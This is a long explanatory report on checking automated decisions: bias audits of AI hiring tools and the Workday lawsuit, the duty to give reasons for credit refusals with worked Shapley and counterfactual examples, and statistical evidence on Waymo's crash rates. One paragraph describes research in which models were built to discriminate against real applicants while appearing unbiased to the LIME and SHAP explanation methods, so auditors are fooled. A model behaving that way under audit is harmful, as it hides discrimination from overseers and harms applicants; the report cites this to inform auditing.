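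The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations would reveal the kind of discrimination against migrant women that Amsterdam's adviser warned about. For a tool that gives scores, the "selection rate" is the share of a group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could therefore have equal selection rates but very unequal interview rates.

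Local Law 144 is an incomplete requirement because it specifies a quantity and a population but no threshold. It sets no minimum ratio and requires no significance test. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help an applicant who sues under Title VII. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or show that the scores predict job performance.

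Few employers appear to have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer doesn't have to publish anything if it decides that its software doesn't substantially assist its hiring decisions. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that ignores the law.

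The city has done little to find out. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but they are unlikely to deter employers if the agency rarely detects violations.

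### Testing language models with invented applicants

Researchers with access to the model behind a hiring tool can test it without an employer's cooperation. They give the model CVs that are identical except for details that suggest the applicant's sex or race, such as a name. Because the researchers assign the names at random, any systematic difference in scores must be caused by the names.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

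That gap is similar to the large employer's in the table. If the favoured group's selection rate is 50%, a gap of 2 points gives an impact ratio of 0.96, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. In a sample of 361,000 split evenly between two groups, the same gap would be about 12 standard deviations from zero. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

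A model's prompt can also affect how it treats different groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to their prompts, such as a company's name, its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. A gap of 12 points fails the four-fifths rule whenever the favoured group's rate is below 60%. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably reduce the gap. Altering the parts of their internal processing that represented race and sex usually reduced it to less than 1 point.

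Black men were disadvantaged in one of the two studies and favored in the other, so an employer can't rely on a published audit of the model inside its hiring tool. It has to test the tool with its own instructions and job descriptions, and test again when the supplier changes the model.

Equal treatment of names does not show that scores measure ability, either. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favoured CVs they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Such a tool could have an impact ratio of 1 for every group even if its scores depended partly on which model an applicant used.

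### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case about hiring software concerns Workday, which supplies more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that its screening tools discriminated against him. The court let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, a theory the EEOC supported at the time, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If that argument succeeds, suppliers of hiring software could be liable alongside the employers that use it.

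On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin has refused to dismiss the claims, most recently in June 2026, but has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate. The Justice Department's opinion explicitly does not address age claims, so it does not directly affect the collective action.

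More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break it up and to reject proposed nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked most of the people who joined, because each customer decides whether to switch the features on. It also says that the data obtained for the case do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for the age claim, which has progressed furthest.

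Workday makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People join such a case because employers turned them down, so they would report these outcomes at both sets of employers whether or not the tools discriminated. A useful comparison would need selection rates for younger and older applicants at both sets. If the impact ratio was 0.8 without the features and 0.6 with them, the features would be a plausible cause, although the employers that enabled them might differ in other ways.

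Workday's objection to treating hundreds of employers as one is stronger. Suppose one employer selects 50% of its applicants and another selects 10%, and each selects older and younger applicants at the same rate. If 80% of the older applicants apply to the more selective employer and 80% of the younger ones to the other, the combined selection rates are 18% and 42%. The impact ratio is then 0.43, although neither employer has a disparity. With millions of applicants, such a gap would also be highly statistically significant. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing applicants within each job and then combining the results.

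The company also argues that recruiters, not its software, decide whom to reject. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such decisions are by having 528 people choose candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not choosing for a real employer, but the result suggests that leaving the final decision to a person does not by itself remove a tool's bias. Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

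## Credit refusals and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants who are refused credit to the reasons. In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when a computer makes the decision. A lender that uses a complex model therefore has to turn a score into a few reasons, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

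### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or of the lender's internal standards.

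The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds rules for scoring systems. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the system scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even one whose relevance is unclear to the applicant. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must say so. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders also can't just list the factors that lowered the applicant's credit bureau score, because they may have refused for other reasons.

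The notice can still leave an applicant with little to act on. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short or how much it mattered. The applicant can check that the lender has the right dates, but can't tell what would have changed the decision.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB explained how these rules apply to machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covers credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) considers whether a lender may pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms when none of them accurately describes why the model refused credit. According to *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), a post on a law firm's blog, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the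 agency holds every lender to the same duty, including one that does not understand its own model well enough to comply. The firm objected that the guidance showed "overt suspicion" of AI.

The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It may since have replaced the first. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, which again requires lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. This is weak evidence, because the number and subject are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that the trade publication may have confused the two.

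The duty does not depend on the answer, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns reasons for refusal. The main change removes disparate impact from the regulation. Hudson Cook's *Sharpen Your Edge*, a law firm's note, also describes the duty as fully intact for lenders that use AI.

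From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

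### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had acted on.

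An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her more information, but the authorities in Vienna could not agree on what it had to disclose. An expert appointed by a second court listed the mathematical formula, the value given to each of her characteristics, and scores that the same formula had produced over a year. The agency said its method was a trade secret.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can exercise their right to contest the decision.

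A formula or a description of every step does not satisfy the requirement on its own, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person concerned. A company cannot use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It also held that if the Austrian court finds that the score the agency sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain why.

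A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's case by case. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. A court that has the formula can check whether a simple explanation matches the model, which an applicant given only the explanation can't do. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling did not settle CK's own dispute, which goes back to the Austrian court.

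The American duty covers refusals by people as well as computers, but a lender can meet it with a list of factors. Under the European right, a person can request an explanation only of an automated decision, but that explanation must show how the data led to the result.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard is the simplest kind of credit model. It gives points for each factor and adds them up, so anyone can see where an applicant lost points. For example, a lender might use two factors and a pass mark of 50. Applicants get 60 points minus one for every 1% of their income spent on debt payments, plus five points for each year of credit history, up to 50.

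Ana earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,200 (40%) of it towards debts, and has a credit history of two years. She gets 20 points for debt and 10 for history, a total of 30, and the lender refuses her.

To say which factor was the main reason for a refusal, the lender has to compare the applicant's points with those of other applicants. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender can use either applicants who only just passed or all applicants as the baseline.

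| | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 36 | 15 | 51 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 40 | 72 |
| Ana's shortfall against those who just passed | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| Ana's shortfall against all applicants | 12 | 30 | 42 |

Ana's main problem is her debt if the lender compares her with applicants who narrowly passed, but her short credit history if it compares her with all applicants. The model is completely transparent and both answers comply with the regulation, but the first would lead her to pay off debts and the second to wait.

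With only two factors, her notice can list both. If a scorecard has 20 factors and the notice has room for four, the choice of baseline can determine which factors are left out. The first baseline is usually more helpful to someone who wants to apply again, because it shows what separated her from the people who barely got a loan.

### Shapley values

A complex model can combine factors instead of adding up separate points for each. Heavy debt may, for example, lower the score much more for someone with a short credit history, which makes it unclear how many points to attribute to each factor. The usual solution comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method starts with a reference applicant, switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and averages each factor's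 effect over every possible order.

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model that also has a pass mark of 50. The reference is a typical approved customer, who spends 20% of income on debt and has an eight-year credit history.

| Debt payments | Credit history | Scorecard | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 years | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 8 years | 60 | 70 |
| 20% | 2 years | 50 | 60 |
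| 40% (Ana) | 2 years (Ana) | 30 | 30 |

For the new model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Change debt first. The score falls from 80 to 70, so debt costs 10 points. Then change history, and the score falls from 70 to 30, so history costs 40.
2. Change history first. The score falls from 80 to 60, so history costs 20 points. Then change debt, and the score falls from 60 to 30, so debt costs 30.
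3. Average the two orders. Debt cost Ana (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and history cost her (40 + 20) / 2 = 30.

The two values add up to 50, the whole gap between Ana and the reference customer. Three factors give six orders to average, and 20 factors give more than a million combinations to score, so software often uses shortcuts or a random sample.

The result depends on the reference customer, just as the scorecard's reasons depended on the baseline. Suppose the lender instead compares Ana with a customer it barely approved, who spends 28% of income on debt, has a history of three and a half years and scores 55. The new model gives 40 to someone with Ana's debt and that customer's history, and 48 to someone with that customer's debt and Ana's history. Debt now lowers her score by (15 + 18) / 2 = 16.5 points and history lowers it by (7 + 10) / 2 = 8.5, so debt becomes the main reason.

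### Factors that move together

Shapley values are harder to interpret when factors are correlated. For example, the scorecard might ignore how much of their credit-card limit people use, while among this lender's customers card use rises and falls exactly with debt payments. One version of the method estimates the score from whatever factors are known so far. Ana's debt can be inferred from her card use, so whichever factor is added first is assigned all 20 lost points, and averaged over all orders each gets 10. Her notice would then list card use, which the scorecard does not use. The CFPB's commentary does not allow this, because the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored.

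Another version changes each factor independently of the rest. It correctly gives card use a value of zero, but it has to score people who don't exist, such as someone with heavy debts and unused cards. A scorecard handles such cases predictably, but a complex model may give them almost any score because its training data included no one like them.

A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased results on the artificial cases that these two popular explanation methods create. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on cases close to the one being explained, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. The explanations often attributed decisions to harmless factors instead of the one that decided the outcome. An auditor who sees only such explanations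 could therefore approve a discriminatory lender.

Correlation can also keep a reason off a notice. If a model scores both card use and debt payments, they share the 20 points. Each may then rank below the fourth reason on the notice, although together they would rank second.

### What would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which change would have reversed the decision. It is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. If the new model's score changes evenly between the values in the table, Ana would have reached 50 points in any of these ways:

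- by paying $800 a month towards debts instead of $1,200
- by waiting three more years
- by waiting one year and paying $900 a month.

Under the old scorecard, Ana would have had to cut her payments to $600 or wait four years. Yet compared with the typical approved customer, her Shapley values are 20 points for debt and 30 for history under both models. She can use them to see how much each factor contributed to her refusal, but not how much she has to change.

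A counterfactual, by contrast, can omit the principal reason for a refusal. If the lender tells Ana only to cut her payments by $400, it leaves out her short history, which may have been that reason. The notice would be useful to her but could violate Regulation B. To help the applicant and comply with the rule, a lender would list the principal factors and add at least one change the applicant can make.

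The suggested change also has to be possible without disturbing the other factors. Ana might reach $800 by paying off her oldest loan. If the lender counts only open accounts, this could shorten her credit history to one year. Her score would then be about 46, and the lender would refuse her again even though she had followed its advice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difficulty from its interviews. Interviewees said that plausible counterfactuals are hard to find and that many programs return the most similar past case with the opposite outcome.

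### Testing the reasons

A lender can test its explanations, just as it tests its predictions. The limits below are examples, and each lender would have to set its own.

| Test | What the lender measures | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of refusals that become approvals when the listed factors are set to the reference values | At least 95% |
| Stability | Share of refused applicants whose main reason changes when their data change by 1% | At most 5% |
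| Agreement | Share of refusals for which two methods give the same main reason | Staff review the rest |
| Usefulness for action | Share of applicants approved after making the suggested change | At least 95% |
| Usefulness for contesting | Share of people who notice an error in the data behind a refusal | Clearly higher than with the old notice |

The fidelity test should cover refused applicants only. Some lenders explain a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it, and the two may agree on 950 of 1,000 applicants. If the complex model refuses 100 people and all 50 disagreements are among them, half of the refused applicants get their reasons from a model that would have approved them. CK's case is an extreme example of the same fault, because the score she received did not lead to the decision she was contesting.

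Companies often use a weaker test called "completeness", which requires the contributions to add up to the model's output. They used it in three of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, including one for loan repayment. Shapley values pass this test by design. Both sets of values for Ana under the new model add up correctly, even though the main reason differs between them.

If debt lowers an applicant's score by 16 points and history lowers it by 15, a small change in income can reverse their order without anything being wrong. When the lender tests stability, it should therefore exclude near ties and look for cases where a small change removes a clear main reason. Disagreement between methods isn't always a fault either. Ana's main reason changes with the baseline because each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the lender has to choose its question before it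 compares methods.

The usefulness of an explanation has to be tested on people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated flat prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a clear model with few factors were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. Seeing inside the model also made participants worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiments involved flat prices rather than loan refusals, and the participants were not receiving explanations of decisions about themselves, but the results are a reason not to assume that more detail helps people find errors.

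Few lenders would find it expensive to run a similar experiment with their own notices. A lender would show volunteers an invented refusal based on a wrong figure, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid, and count how many spot the error. If 20% spot it with the old notice, reliably detecting a rise to 30% with a new one takes about 300 people per group, by the sample-size formula used for Booking.com's experiments.

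### Who used the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from about 20 companies and non-profit organisations, described how their organisations used these tools. Explanations went mostly to the engineers who built the models and wanted to find faults in them, and seldom to the people affected. None of the eight deployments the paper lists was for refused applicants; the users were engineers in five cases and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators in the other three.

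The interviewees gave several reasons. Explanations often contradicted experts' beliefs, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some could reveal private information about the people in the training data. One researcher said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and that in some organisations it had become a formality.

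Many organisations treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. That helps engineers find faults, but it is risky for refusal notices. If a model penalises people for the age of their car, a loan officer may reject that explanation as absurd and prefer one that mentions income. The applicant would then get a plausible but false reason, which the American rule forbids.

The interviews are from 2020 or earlier, and most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so the findings may not describe lenders today. But they show that a company can use explanation tools widely without giving its customers better reasons.

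### Explaining a complex model or using a simple one

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. If explanations are right nine times out of ten, one applicant in ten gets a wrong reason, and nobody knows which applicants those are. With an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, the lender can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the model.

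Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models predict less well. She argues that for tables whose columns each have a clear meaning, many models usually reach about the same accuracy, and one of them is likely to be simple. One data scientist who spoke to Bhatt and colleagues similarly wondered whether five factors might work as well as the 60 in use.

Evidence from credit data is mixed on whether interpretable models predict as accurately as complex ones. In 2018 the scoring company FICO released records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines and invited researchers to explain a complex model of who would repay. Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. But Lessmann, Baesens and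 colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring*, compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several, particularly those that combine many models, predicted significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard interpretable method.

These results are compatible. Basic logistic regression can only add up straight-line effects, whereas newer interpretable models, such as the one Amsterdam used, can also fit curves. Two models that tie on FICO's data may also still differ by enough to matter to a large lender. If researchers test two models on 2,000 applicants and their predictions differ for 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 1.4 percentage points either way. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a 1.4-point difference in accuracy means 1,400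 more wrong decisions a year.

Better predictions can help applicants too, if the lender uses them to approve people whom a simpler model would refuse. This is the best argument for complex models, and a lender that relies on it should be able to show the extra approvals.

However, an interpretable model solves only part of the problem. Its reasons are faithful to the model, but Ana's scorecard was fully transparent and still produced two different main reasons. Showing an applicant every factor in a 200-factor model also does not make the model understandable to them.

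A lender can find out which kind of model is more accurate by building both and testing them on the same set of its own past borrowers. Suppose it makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $5,000 on each default. If the complex model reduced defaults from 3% to 2.9% with the same number of approvals, it would save $500,000 a year. The lender can compare that saving with the cost of producing and testing explanations and of defending wrong ones.

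## Driverless taxis and the proof of rare harms

A lender that makes 100,000 loans a year sees thousands of defaults, which is enough to compare two models. A driverless taxi company can't measure its worst outcome, fatal crashes, this way. Human drivers in the United States travel roughly 90 million miles for every road death, so the company has to decide whether its cars are safe enough long before it has much data on deaths.

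Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its former rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

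> e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, then by the rule of three the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had at least one death more than 95% of the time.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made this calculation for driverless cars in 2016, using the 2013 US death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to prove that its death rate is no higher.

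Many good fleets would fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of having none. If one death occurred, the company would need to reach about 435 million miles in total without a second.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose it really causes 20% fewer deaths, and human drivers would cause H deaths over the same distance. The typical chance variation in a count is its square root. By the same reasoning as for Booking.com's experiments, an 80% chance of a significant result requires the expected gap, 0.2H, to equal 1.96√H + 0.84√(0.8H). That gives an H of about 184 deaths, or 17 billion miles. Larger improvements are easier to detect:

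| True reduction in deaths | Miles for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17 billion |
| 50% | 2.3 billion |
| 80% | 660 million |

Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need more than 80 years to show a 20% improvement.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, their true rate could still have been as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles.

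The rule also holds only if deaths are independent. Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a fault that causes one crash can soon cause another.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

Waymo therefore compares more common harms. Its latest peer-reviewed crash comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports that its injury-crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 92% for crashes involving pedestrians, 82% each for those involving cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% for those at intersections.

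Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, which applies the same methods in five metropolitan areas, reports a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals, calculated from these counts, allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. The human records cover billions of miles, so they add very little uncertainty.

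| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
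| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the earlier data that Teoh and colleagues examined, Waymo's car was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

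The data from all cities combined are sufficient for injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. The count of three serious crashes could rise, because Waymo classifies these cases from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. If the count doubled to six, the reduction would still be 90%.

Data from a single city, or on some types of crash, include too few events to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. With no serious crashes in that distance, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate at 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. For head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, Waymo had 9 against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

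Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. Human drivers in the same areas are in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate is 80% lower, it would need about 330 million miles for a good chance of a significant result. It probably passed that distance in the autumn of 2026, so a first comparison of deaths may soon be possible.

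### How the human benchmark is built

US companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Human drivers often report nothing. Waymo takes its human rates from police records and makes three main adjustments:

- It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where its own cars drove, which excludes freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.
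- It assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, an estimate from NHTSA, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68.

The last adjustment raises the human injury rate by 47%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it probably understates its advantage on those measures. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

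The choice of area matters more. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Their benchmark did not correct for unreported crashes, and it covered the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, although Waymo drove mostly in the denser city. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 47% below theirs. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo because it counts all of Waymo's known injury crashes but only the human drivers' crashes that police recorded. Still, the gap between the two results shows how much a percentage can depend on the benchmark.

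### An outside count of the same crashes

Teoh and colleagues work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers fund, and it paid for their study. They removed minor crashes from Waymo's total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles would have been reported, including doubtful cases.

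Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

The study could not show whether driverless taxis are more or less dangerous than human drivers to the most vulnerable road users. Its three crashes with cyclists gave a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later figures cover more than five times the distance and are much stronger evidence on this point.

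The IIHS study is a preprint, and judging crashes from written descriptions is subjective. It also relies on Waymo for the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to report theirs. The study is still useful because it also found a large reduction, using a different method with different weaknesses. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on automated driving systems, needs no mileage because it compares only the mix of crash types. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

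### Insurance claims as evidence of safety

Insurers already keep records relevant to safety because they need them to set prices. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims involving Waymo's cars with those involving human drivers in the same postcode areas. In these claims, other people seek payment for damage or injuries.

Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. By the rule of three, the true injury-claim rate could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles, although Waymo describes the result as having "completely eliminated" injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring such cars, reports that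 the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, which means that some injury claims had appeared over the longer distance.

Because newer cars have better safety equipment, the second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come mainly from modern vehicles.

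Liability claims partly measure who was responsible for a crash, which crash counts do not. A driver who is hit while stationary has been in a crash but will seldom owe anyone money. Claims also depend on people's decisions. Someone may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, and a company could settle small cases without involving an insurer. Waymo helped to produce both studies and has an interest in the results, as it does in its own crash papers.

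### Is the average driver a high enough standard?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues also say that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe", though they defend the average as a useful baseline.

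Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver measures the effect of adding them to today's traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But it does compare its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. As a rough calculation, if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, they would have had 512 over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Waymo's cars had 183, which is still 64% fewer.

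Another objection is that Waymo's taxis sometimes drive empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty, and 81% of those crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was inside. If the empty cars had carried passengers and caused injuries as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is similar.

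Fewer crashes per mile also do not guarantee fewer crashes overall, because taxis can add miles of driving. If a taxi replaces a five-mile car journey but drives another three miles empty, the risk of an injury crash still falls by about 70%. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the taxi adds eight miles of driving and some risk of a crash.

Waymo argues against waiting for better technology by citing a later RAND study, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than holding out for much safer ones. This argument assumes that the early cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo has good evidence of this for injuries but not yet for deaths.

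### Dangerous behaviour that crash rates miss

In the Cruise collision, another vehicle hit the pedestrian first and threw them into the path of the driverless car. The car then dragged the pedestrian, probably adding to their injuries. A crash rate would count this as one crash, started by the other vehicle, and would not reflect the dragging.

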